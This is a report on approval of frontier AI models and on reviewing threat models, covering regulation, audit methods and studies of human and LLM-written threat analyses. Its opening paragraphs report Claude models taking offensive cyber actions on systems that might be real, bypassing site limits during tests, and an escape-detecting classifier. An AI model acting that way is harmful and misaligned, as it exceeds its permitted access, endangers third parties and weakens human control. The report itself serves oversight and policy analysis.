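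Anthropic says the actions had minimal impact and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. Those earlier incidents happened during exercises in which it had told Claude to carry out cyberattacks. In its September assessment, Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was not a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic also reported, reassuringly, that the models kept to the exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide what they had done. But the edited test is a good reason not to rely on a warning in the prompt to keep an exercise away from real systems.

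Anthropic had already tightened its controls in August. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. A check for escapes may not detect a model misusing web access it is allowed to have, such as by filling in a form. After the October findings, Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). That removes the threat during those tests but makes them less like real use. It doesn't address employees' everyday use, where some of the incidents also happened.

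Companies need to approve a powerful model before first giving it tools, and again before releasing it. The first approval can be much narrower. It should state which outside systems the model can reach, who is monitoring it, and how to stop it.

### Whether companies should decide for themselves

The companies' best argument is that they know their models better than anyone else and can change a safeguard in days. Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how developers build and test AI, so a careful leading company can improve the whole industry, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some job candidates join the company for that reason and tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. Amodei considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly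 because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Critics reply that outsiders can't check whether the companies' decisions are sound. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could clearly verify or refute. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and good results on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to do well on them. Auditors don't solve this if they have no agreed standard to audit against.

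Anthropic has done more than its policy requires. The policy requires a full external review only when a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a model past the automated-research threshold, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They can see evidence that the company won't publish, which partly answers Cotra's complaint. But they can't block a release, and METR's heavily redacted assessment shows how little of what they see may reach the public.

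The companies' knowledge is a good reason for them to write the threat models and run most of the tests, but a weaker reason for them to judge the results, because they lose money and fall behind rivals when a model isn't approved. The collective action problem makes this worse. If stopping alone would do a company too much harm, its decision-makers will find it hard to refuse approval, however good their analysis. Anthropic similarly recommends in its policy that third parties decide whether each developer's safety argument is adequate.

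## Government oversight of the most capable models and proposals for approval

In the EU and the US, a developer doesn't need a government's permission to release a general-purpose AI model, however capable it is. Developers do have to write down what could go wrong and send some of that analysis to an authority. Several proposals, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, would let a government stop a release.

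### The EU code of practice

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the weights secure. They can show compliance by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it.

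Under the code, developers write their own risk scenarios, but these must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other risks. For vehicles, Regulation 155 similarly combines a fixed list with a duty to look beyond it. For each risk, the developer works out how the harm could occur, tests the model, and compares the result with acceptance criteria that it sets itself.

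The developer promises to go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it explains its reasoning in a model report. The report must also give the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold, which is most important when approval rests on the model's limited capabilities.

The Commission's AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith may send an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later, when customers may already have the model.

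The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require new safeguards, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. However, developers do not need the EU's approval before they put a model on the market. A recall does little good if the developer has published the weights, because anyone may already have a copy.

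### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California first tried something stricter. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill called SB 1047 in 2024, and a California Assembly analysis describes its successor, SB 53, as much narrower and "very light-touch". Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four duties for certain developers:

- publish a safety framework
- post a report before making a new frontier model available to others
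- send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services
- report critical safety incidents

In *California's SB 53*, Glassman explains that the law is aimed mainly at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophe, roughly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Each company writes its own scenarios for how a catastrophe could happen and decides how much risk to accept.

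A large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty makes the frameworks enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, because the state cannot penalise a company for publishing a weak framework that covers the required topics.

SB 53 covers catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of a model, which EU rules can miss because their duties generally begin when a model goes on the market. Large developers must send summaries of any such risk they find to the state. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests, so the public can't read them. It doesn't let officials stop a release. An earlier draft, included in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped that requirement.

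New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the negotiated version doesn't include that rule.

### Voluntary agreements

At the White House in September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The administration was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. At the signing event, the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

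On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the US, China, Google or Meta. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The agreement has no deadlines or common risk limits, so two signatories could get the same test result and make opposite decisions without violating the agreement.

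### Amodei's outline

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei proposed five principles for US legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or begin using one internally. They disclose serious incidents, and share sensitive details with independent evaluators or regulators.
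2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test the models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is "unacceptable".
3. Evaluators work inside every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A much more capable model has to wait before it can help build its successors.
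5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle would create a real approval power over models before they reached any customer. Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions. However, the outline doesn't define an unacceptable risk, so even a fair process could produce inconsistent decisions.

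*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) says the wait in the fourth principle would be 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training each model before using it for research on improving future ones. METR published its review of Anthropic's August risk report about two months after the report, so 14 days would be too short for a similar review.

How much a wait would slow development depends on what the company can do in the meantime. Suppose a company takes 120 days to build each model. If it can't start the next model without using the newest one, a 90-day wait stretches the cycle to 210 days. If the previous model is nearly as useful, the company can start at once and lose very little time.

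A company might also avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Five improvements of 10% each compound to 61%, because 1.1⁵ = 1.61, yet no single step may count as "significantly" more capable. A law could prevent this by requiring each new model to be compared with the last one that went through a full wait.

The fifth principle has the least detail. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, discusses one form it could take, regulating when developers may build AI above a specified capability level. According to VandeHei and Allen, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have also called for shared limits on how far AI can surpass humans. Under their proposal, developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing the next threshold.

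### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a more detailed plan, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in September 2025. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data, weights and details of how they trained the model on request. Anyone who released a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day.

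A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, and the minimum fine would take most of that. A company with $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and could easily afford the minimum, though the bill allows higher fines.

The department would run classified tests, including attacks by skilled testers, and give each developer a report. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer could do badly on every test and still release the model, as long as it had taken part and supplied what the department asked for. The ban also applies only to releases outside the company, so a developer could keep using a dangerous model for its own research.

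Congress would define the threat scenarios only in outline, and some are very broad. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any behaviour contrary to a system's instructions, which could cover a chatbot that ignores a word limit. The list of incidents also includes serious damage to the labour market, which a laboratory test can hardly measure. The Energy Department would have to narrow these definitions before its results were very informative.

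The limit of 10²⁶ operations could also miss a capable model from a developer that trains efficiently. The department could propose a new definition, but only Congress could put it into effect. If the department asked for the weights, it would hold copies of several companies' most valuable asset in one place, so its own systems would need a threat model.

The bill's supporters could reply that it is meant to collect evidence first. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system, including standards and licensing requirements. *Review* (2025), from the blog Chemical Facility Security News, nevertheless calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme and notes that it provides no new money.

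### Other bills in Congress

In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block some unsafe models, subject to appeal in a federal court. It would also create a "duty of care" requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators disagreed about who should test the models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The commerce secretary might be able to ask for proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). By the end of the month, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

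A House draft bill from June would require twice-yearly audits of four leading developers and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The freeze could remove more oversight than the audits add, depending on which state laws it covered.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but one of the academics Stanton interviewed expects President Trump to veto any regulation they pass.

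### Approval modelled on drug regulation

The idea of an "FDA for AI" is older than any of these bills. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency with the power to approve some algorithms before sale, and Altman told the Senate in 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. Hawley and Blumenthal also proposed licensing that year, and their 2025 bill is milder than that plan.

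A drug company needs the FDA's permission twice. Before testing a new drug on people, it submits its evidence and test plan, and the FDA has 30 days to object. After the trials, it must show that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. An equivalent system for AI would require approval before a developer gives a model access to tools and real systems, and again before release. The developer would write the threat scenarios and a test plan, and the regulator could reject either before testing began.

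In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell point out several problems with applying FDA-style approval to AI, including the difficulty of defining the product and deep uncertainty about the harms. A pill stays the same after approval, but an AI company can give a model new tools or train it further. Drug trials also estimate how often side effects will occur in similar patients, but no trial can estimate how often someone will try to misuse a model.

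The main proposals differ most in the standard a developer would have to meet:

| Proposal | What the developer submits | Who writes the threat scenarios | Standard | Can the government block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's outline | Risk assessments and incident reports | The company, with outside testers covering set areas | No "unacceptable" risk | Yes, and also training and internal use |
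| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Code, data, weights and training details, on request | Congress in outline, then the Energy Department | Taking part in the programme | Only if the developer doesn't take part |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Possibly proof of reasonable steps | Not settled | Duty of care | Yes, with an appeal to a court |
| Drug-style approval | Threat scenarios, test plan and results | The developer, subject to the regulator's review | Benefits outweigh risks | Yes, unless the developer proves its case |

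### The case for government approval

Supporters argue that companies can't be trusted to judge risks that they profit from taking. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups urged Senate leaders to require independent audits and to let the government set binding standards. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) supports part of their case. Most of the company frameworks it examined use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it is unclear who has the final say.

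This conflict of interest is a good reason to have an outside judge, but that judge could be an auditor or a court. The argument for requiring approval *before* release depends on how severe and irreversible the harm could be. Fines and lawsuits come after the harm, and no company could pay the damages from a pandemic. A binding rule would also help a careful developer that fears falling behind competitors if it stops alone. Amodei similarly warns that one unsafe company could endanger the public even if all the others behave safely.

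### Objections and replies

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would get rules that protect them from competitors. Sacks argues that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, while businesses with many small custom models can't. Exempting small developers, as SB 53 largely does, addresses much of this objection. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, particularly those people can download and modify. Covering these models would close the gap left by an exemption, but would bring back the compliance costs Sacks objects to. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would be better than one based on revenue, and the government could pay for small developers' tests.

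Weak measurement is a more serious problem for approval. METR wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk of misalignment, and a regulator would have to rely on much the same methods, so it might approve a dangerous model and give the public false confidence. Checking companies' practices as well as their models would partly address this. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for rigorous outside assessment of companies' safety and security practices. For example, an auditor can find out who has access to a model's weights even if no test can show how the model would behave with more freedom.

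Companies also have to decide whether to release models with this weak evidence, so lawmakers have to decide what happens when it is inconclusive. Under drug-style approval, the model stays off the market, while under the EU's rules it generally stays on sale unless the Commission acts. The developer should bear the burden of proof when withdrawal would come too late, such as when it plans to publish the weights of a very capable model or use the model to build its successor. For most other models, the power to withdraw them is probably enough.

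Delay can also do harm. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing down, but it also mentions that Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The proposed 60- to 90-day wait would limit this harm because it restricts using a model to build other models and doesn't stop doctors or scientists from using it. Requiring full approval would delay them as well. The FDA aims to finish a standard drug review in ten months, by which time an AI model could be out of date. An approval law would also need a fast route for safety fixes, or a known weakness could remain open during the review.

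The last major objection is that foreign developers won't wait. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against regulation that would "smother American innovation". Amodei's answer is to combine domestic rules with limits on China's access to chips and data centres, better protection for weights, and action against distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Since 2023, China has itself required many public generative AI services to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. This shows that a government can require checks before launch and still have a competitive AI industry, but not that a country can test for catastrophic risks without falling behind, because China's checks mainly concern content.

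## Checking a threat model and knowing how far to trust it

Approvers usually see a threat model only after it is finished, and they have far less time than the people who wrote it. They can seldom repeat the whole analysis, but they can learn a lot in a day or two by checking a few parts against the real system.

### A reviewer's procedure

The reviewer should start with the running system and work back to the diagram. The reviewer can ask an engineer to send a real request, follow it through the logs, and look on the diagram for each program it reaches. At Fabrikam, this might turn up a translation service added after the analysis. *Checking Threat Modeling Data Flow Diagrams for Implementation Conformance and Security* (Abi-Antoun, Wang and Torr, 2006) warns that a diagram may not show all the entry points in the finished software. A diagram older than the last major release is a bad sign,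 as is one that nobody on the current team can explain.

Tracing a request through the system also helps because even an accurate diagram leaves things out. In *Security Threat Modeling*, Sion, Yskout and colleagues argue that limiting the notation to five symbols makes it easy to adopt but has significant drawbacks. Reviewers may also overrate diagrams. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* (2025), 98 students tried to tell real threats from fabricated ones. Some had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages. Adding a data flow diagram made no significant difference to how well they did, although they thought it was useful.

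The reviewer should check the assumptions next. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) reports that people often leave them implicit, so a missing list is a common fault. A list can also be useless. When Shostack arrived at Microsoft, the first of the 17 steps in its threat-modelling process was to list every assumption, but nobody ever used the list, according to *How could LLMs change threat modeling* on the Shostack + Friends Blog.

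For each optimistic assumption, the reviewer should ask which threats would need to be added to the model if it were false, then try to disprove one or two of the assumptions. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) describes a team of students who assumed that a system had unlimited storage and therefore left some of the denial-of-service threats out of their analysis.

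After that, the reviewer should pick several high-rated threats, plus a few others, and follow each to its control and the original test results. A summary of the results may leave out the model version or the number of attempts. It is even better to run one of the tests again. The authors shouldn't choose the sample, because they would naturally choose the threats they had documented best. If one threat in five has a missing or failed test, a random sample of ten will include at least one of these about 89% of the time:

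1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89.

Ratings that cluster just under the limit are a warning sign. Suppose each threat's risk score is its likelihood times its impact, both rated from 1 to 5, and the approver rejects any score of 12 or more. The highest passing score is 10, and only two of the 25 combinations produce it (2 × 5 and 5 × 2). If a third of the threats score exactly 10, the reviewer should ask to see the earlier drafts. There may be an innocent explanation, such as several similar threats, but the team that scored them should be able to give it.

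To find missing threats, the reviewer should write a short list of their own before reading the threat model's list, which would otherwise shape what they look for. They should also check whether the threat model's list is specific to the product, for example by substituting another product's name and seeing whether the list still makes sense. *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions* (Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2025) says that a useful description identifies the design flaw and a remedy, explains why the threat matters, and fits the system at hand. It criticises a chatbot's analysis of a biometric login, which warned of repeated guessing and recommended limits on attempts. That advice would suit almost any login. Another tool listed "log all successful and failed authentication attempts" as a threat, though it is a control.

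The tests can have gaps too. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) draws on 932 papers to sort attacks on language models into 507 types. None of the six public test sets it examined covers any of the 27 types that disrupt the service. A team that relied on those sets could report excellent results without testing whether an attacker could slow the system down or run up its bill.

Finally, the reviewer should ask the engineers what they would have built without the analysis. They might mention a permission they removed or a design they rejected. If nobody can think of anything, the team probably did the analysis after making all the important decisions. The written record is less reliable on this point. Shostack observes that much of the value of threat modelling comes from people working through a design together, and that people have little reason to write down an idea they quickly dropped. If the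 document mentions no rejected designs, the reviewer should therefore talk to the engineers before drawing any conclusion.

### How many threats people find and miss

Most controlled studies of threat modelling have tested students using STRIDE on ordinary software. Scandariato and colleagues observed 57 master's students over three years analysing a system for publishing digital newspapers. The students worked in teams of three to five, with about 50 pages of documentation and a catalogue of STRIDE threats. Two of the researchers marked the results in the first two years, and one in the third.

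In the first two years, the average team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, but missed 39. A type of threat counted as missed if it was in the catalogue and applied to the system, but the team gave no example of it. The study therefore couldn't detect threats missing from the catalogue.

The student teams' results varied widely. One team found 53 threats and missed 2, but also reported 15 incorrect ones. Another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent longer didn't find more correct threats. The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and didn't seem to realise how much they had missed. An approver should therefore give little weight to a team's confidence or the hours it spent.

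In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated an earlier experiment with a smaller group of students. Some checked each element of the diagram, and the others checked each interaction between elements. Neither study found a significant difference between the two variants in speed or in the share of reported threats that were correct.

| Study | Participants | Correct threats per hour | Share of reported threats that were correct | Share of threats missed |
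|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, years 1 and 2 | 41 students | 1.8 per person | 81% | 64% |
| Scandariato and colleagues, year 3 | 16 students | 0.5 per person | 76% | 69% |
| Earlier experiment that Mbaka and Tuma repeated | 110 students | 4.35 per team (elements); 3.27 (interactions) | 62%; 58% | Not given in the replication |
| Mbaka and Tuma | 45 students | 2.5 per team (elements); 3.57 (interactions) | 40%; 43% | Not measured |

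The hourly rates are not directly comparable. Scandariato and colleagues added up the hours of everyone in a team but left out the time spent writing up the threats. Including that time would have halved the first rate to 0.9. Mbaka and Tuma timed whole teams, nearly all of them pairs, so their rates come to roughly 1.3 and 1.8 per person. The students in the third year of the older study also had a harder task, because their diagrams had 47 elements on average, compared with 14 before.

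The scoring also differed. Mbaka and Tuma counted a threat as incorrect if its description was missing, even if the category was right. One team had 63 incorrect threats, mostly for reasons like this, so the low figure of 40% partly reflects poor record-keeping. But a reviewer couldn't check a threat that has no description either.

Professionals may do better than students, especially on systems they know well. But Scandariato and colleagues gave their students more training than most people at Microsoft received at the time, and Microsoft had never published figures on how well STRIDE worked. The high miss rate is a good reason to assume any single analysis is incomplete.

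### Whether threat modelling prevents incidents

Finding threats is useful only if it leads to a safer system, and there is some evidence that it changes what people design. In the third year of their study, Scandariato and colleagues had four teams write security requirements before and after using STRIDE. At first, all four neglected how users would prove their identity, even though their instructions mentioned it. Afterwards, they added requirements such as protecting passwords in transit, ending idle sessions and watching for suspicious logins. The teams were working on the same problem a second time, so they might have improved somewhat without STRIDE.

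In *The Battle for New York* (2018), Stevens, Votipka and colleagues came closer to measuring real security. They introduced threat modelling at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city's computer systems. After less than two hours of training, staff identified 147 different ways to reduce the risks. Stevens's conference slides report that, as a result, the agency blocked 541 intrusion attempts, stopped the hijacking of five privileged accounts, and fixed three flaws in public web servers over 120 days.

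The three flaws are the most convincing result, because they were real weaknesses that outsiders could have reached. The 541 blocked attempts are harder to interpret, since the agency's existing defences might have stopped many of them. The study had no comparison group, and Stevens acknowledges that the staff may have behaved as they thought the researchers wanted.

No study seems to have shown that products with threat models have fewer incidents than similar products without them. A simple comparison would be misleading, because a company that does threat modelling probably also tests more and fixes flaws faster. A fair test would randomly assign some teams to do threat modelling and then follow every team's products for years. Because serious incidents are rare, the test would need many teams.

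### Tests on an AI system

In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried three AI-specific methods on a real system at a small company. Much like Fabrikam's report writer, the system reads customers' emails and attachments, processes them with language models, and produces market reports. The researchers compared the threats found with each method against the OWASP Top 10 for language models, leaving out one category that didn't apply.

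All three methods covered poisoning, leaks of sensitive information and exhaustion of computing resources. Two also covered prompt injection. None covered the other five categories:

- tampering through suppliers
- unsafe handling of the model's output
- giving the model too much freedom to act
- leaks of the system prompt
- misinformation

A reviewer can use these five as a first check for gaps. They matter a great deal for a system built on a rented model, where the supplier is hard to inspect and other software may act on the output. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest extending tools that draw diagrams from source code to also pick up the AI components a system depends on. This would help with suppliers, but the code may not show whether a manager will read a report before acting on it.

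The results come from a single system, and the researchers decided which threats matched which category. They chose the methods through a literature search in June 2025, so the study doesn't show how newer methods such as PHANTOM-B perform.

Seven of the company's developers then rated the methods from a summary, without having used them. They preferred ThreatFinderAI, the only one with its own software. One said that prompt injection was "a real eye-opener" and that the team would not have noticed the risk of data leaking through cloud services. This suggests that AI-specific methods can teach developers about risks, but not that the company's system became safer.

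### Threat models written by language models

A language model can write a long threat model from a diagram and a description of the system. Researchers have scored these threat models in several ways, and the scores mean different things.

One way to check a threat model is to compare its list of threats with lists that people wrote. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) collected 56 threat models that six tools had generated for two systems with biometric logins, and used software to match their threats with those of novices and experts. The tools' threats were somewhat similar to the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall, especially at finding the threats that experts found.

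Grofsky (2025) got better results with the tool AegisShield, comparing more than 8,000 generated threats with 243 expert threats from 15 case studies. The generated threats were easier to read and similar in meaning to the experts'. The tool also linked 85.4% of them to techniques in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional cyberattacks. None of these measures counts the threats that the tool missed. A clear description of a well-known attack could also score well even if the attack didn't apply to the system.

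Testing a tool on software with known flaws is more informative. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) compares the researchers' own tool, which uses GPT-5, with Microsoft's older rule-based tool. They tested both on two applications deliberately built with flaws for security training. Each tool was given the design but not the list of flaws, and an expert then judged which flaws were covered by the threats it identified.

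| Tool and input | Known flaws covered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 tool, least information | 53 of 70 (76%) |
| GPT-5 tool, best single prompt for each application | 61 of 70 (87%) |
| GPT-5 tool, two sets of results combined for one application | 65 of 70 (93%) |
| Microsoft's tool | 39 of 70 (56%) |

The GPT-5 tool's best figure, 93%, is slightly inflated because it combines results from two prompts, while Microsoft's tool ran once. But the GPT-5 tool did better even with the least information. The tools differed most on the ten flaws in an AI customer-support feature. Microsoft's tool missed all ten, while the best versions of the GPT-5 tool covered them all.

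The researchers were testing their own tool. They didn't count false alarms, so a tool that listed every imaginable threat would have scored 100%. GPT-5's training data may also have included these applications. The researchers renamed the applications to reduce this risk, but a model might still recognise a familiar design, so a company's unpublished product would be a harder test.

Other studies have used language models as judges or compared their answers. *ThreatForest* (2026) uses a panel of language models to score attack trees produced by other language models, and a further check can lower a score but never raise it. This guards against generous scoring, but the paper acknowledges that the judges may share the generator's blind spots. *PriMod4AI* (Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues, 2026) used two language models to find privacy threats in two AI systems and reported broad coverage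 and consistent results. Two models can agree because they learned from similar text, so their agreement is weak evidence that a list of threats is complete.

The output can also contain errors. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026), language models sorted threats to mobile networks into STRIDE categories. Some produced categories that are not in STRIDE, and others gave explanations that contradicted their own answers. A reader who knows STRIDE would notice these mistakes, but a manager with no security training might not.

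In *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack warns that language models sound confident, which makes people believe them, and produce text so tedious that people stop reading carefully. Judging a threat model written by one also takes some skill at threat modelling, which the people most tempted to use such a tool may lack. Shostack accepts that using one may still be better than doing no threat modelling or leaving it to untrained people. The post praises several commercial tools, and Shostack discloses being on the advisory board of a company that makes one of them.

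Newer models have probably surpassed some of the weaker results. *Facilitating Threat Modeling by Leveraging Large Language Models* (Elsharef, Zeng and Gu, 2024) used Llama 2, a 2023 model, to answer 72 questions about 12 design documents. Two people judged more than 75% of the answers acceptable, but this is weak evidence of how current models would perform. Mollaeefar and colleagues found that a tool's performance depended about equally on its prompts and its model's reasoning ability, so their tools should improve with better models. Even GPT-5 is more than a year old. Shostack's doubts about whether chatbots can find relevant threats therefore look increasingly out of date.

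The warning about readers still applies and could become more important, because as generated threat models improve, the remaining errors will be harder to spot and reviewers may check less. Even a better generating model also can't identify a test server that an engineer left running if its input doesn't mention the server.

An approver should ask which documents the AI model read to draft the threat model, and which threats people added, removed or corrected. If people made no changes, the approver should treat the threat model as a first draft.

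Reviewers can also give a language model the diagram without the authors' list of threats, then ask the authors about any relevant threat that only the model lists. *Benchmarking the effectiveness of multi-agent LLMs in collaborative privacy threat modeling* (Bissoli, Mollaeefar and Ranise, 2026) found that several models working together could produce more accurate and complete lists of privacy threats. Models running on an organisation's own computers did about as well as cloud services, so reviewers may not have to send a confidential diagram to another company.

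### The authors want approval

The conflict of interest in companies' release decisions also affects the threat model. Even without lying, the people who write it can understate a threat or stop looking once they have enough to satisfy the approver. The best remedy is an outside reviewer who chooses what to check, sees the original test results and can talk to the engineers without a manager present.

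The developer decides how much an outside reviewer can see, unless a law or contract entitles the reviewer to more. METR, for example, relied on Anthropic's own account when it reviewed the company's risk report. A reviewer who depends on the developer for future work also has a reason to soften criticism, so it is better for the customer or regulator to choose the reviewer.

Independence doesn't guarantee a good review either. Mbaka and Tuma (2024) point out in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* that nobody had studied how deeply analysts must examine a system before they can tell whether the reported threats are valid. They planned an experiment with professionals, after a pilot with 41 students. Until there are good results on this, an approver can't assume a two-day review is long enough just because it is common.

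### Nobody can measure completeness

A reviewer can show that a threat model is missing a particular threat, but nobody can demonstrate that the model is complete, even if an approver asks for that. Hernan and colleagues admitted in 2006 that they lacked a measure of threat-model quality, and Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025) say in *ThreMoLIA* that there is still no agreed benchmark.

One partial remedy is to have two people or teams analyse the system separately. When Scandariato and colleagues looked at the two categories with the most missed threats, they found no particular threat that the teams kept forgetting. If each team misses 64% of threats at random, two teams together would miss

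0.64 × 0.64 = 0.41, or 41%,

and three would miss 26%.

The overlap between the two lists also gives a rough estimate of what both teams missed. Suppose one analyst finds 30 threats, another finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The first analyst found 12 of the second's 20, or 60%. If the first analyst also found 60% of all the threats, the total is about

30 ÷ 0.6 = 50.

Together they found 38, so about 12 are still missing. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations.

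The calculation assumes that the analysts work independently and that all threats are equally easy to find. But two people with the same training tend to miss the same threats, which makes the estimate too low. If neither has heard of membership inference, comparing their lists won't reveal it. The second analyst should therefore have a different background, such as data science instead of network security.

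Using Adamov and colleagues' approach, an approver could also ask the threat model's authors to analyse a test system with known flaws, including some in its AI parts, and count how many they find. This measures their skill without relying on anyone's opinion of their report. It can't show how carefully they worked on the real product, and it covers only the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to include.

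### Paperwork can replace security

When approval depends on a document, people put their effort into the document. Shostack describes how quick whiteboard sessions, which found important threats and let teams change course, gave way to slower processes that produced more paperwork and less value. Each extra form may have had a good reason, but a team can still end up spending far more time on formatting than on the design.

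An approver can counter this by making part of the review a live exercise. At Fabrikam, the approver might say, "The sales team wants the model to send its own emails. Show me what changes." A team that uses its threat model will go to the diagram, add the new connection and start naming threats, while one that wrote the document only for approval will struggle. But such exercises depend on the approver's skill and are hard to compare between products, so a regulator that must justify its decisions will still need written evidence.

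It also helps if the records come from the work itself. The developers in Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' study wanted short checklists and a link to the task tracker they already used. Each threat would then have an owner and a date without anyone having to write a separate report. But developers can close a task without fixing anything, so the reviewer still has to look at the test.

### Secrecy prevents outside checks

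A detailed threat model would help an attacker, so companies have a legitimate reason to keep it private. But secrecy also hides poor work, and customers can't tell whether an unpublished threat model is any good. Some projects publish more than most companies would. SecureDrop, software that lets anonymous sources send documents to journalists, has a public analysis of the threats it is meant to resist and the assumptions behind its security, so anyone can check it for mistakes.

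A company that can't go that far can publish a summary and give the full version to a regulator or outside reviewer who must keep it confidential. The summary should cover the scope, the main assumptions, the kinds of attacker the company considered, and any serious risks it has accepted. Customers need the assumptions most, since a hospital, for example, can check whether its network is as secure as the maker assumed.

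Readers of a summary still have to trust whoever saw the rest, and the company has an incentive to withhold embarrassing material as well as dangerous material. It should let the outside reviewer state publicly how much the company withheld, whether security justified each omission, and whether the missing material would make a reader more worried. If the company is about to fix a flaw, it can set a date for publishing the details, but a flaw it can't fix may have to stay secret for as long as the product is in use.
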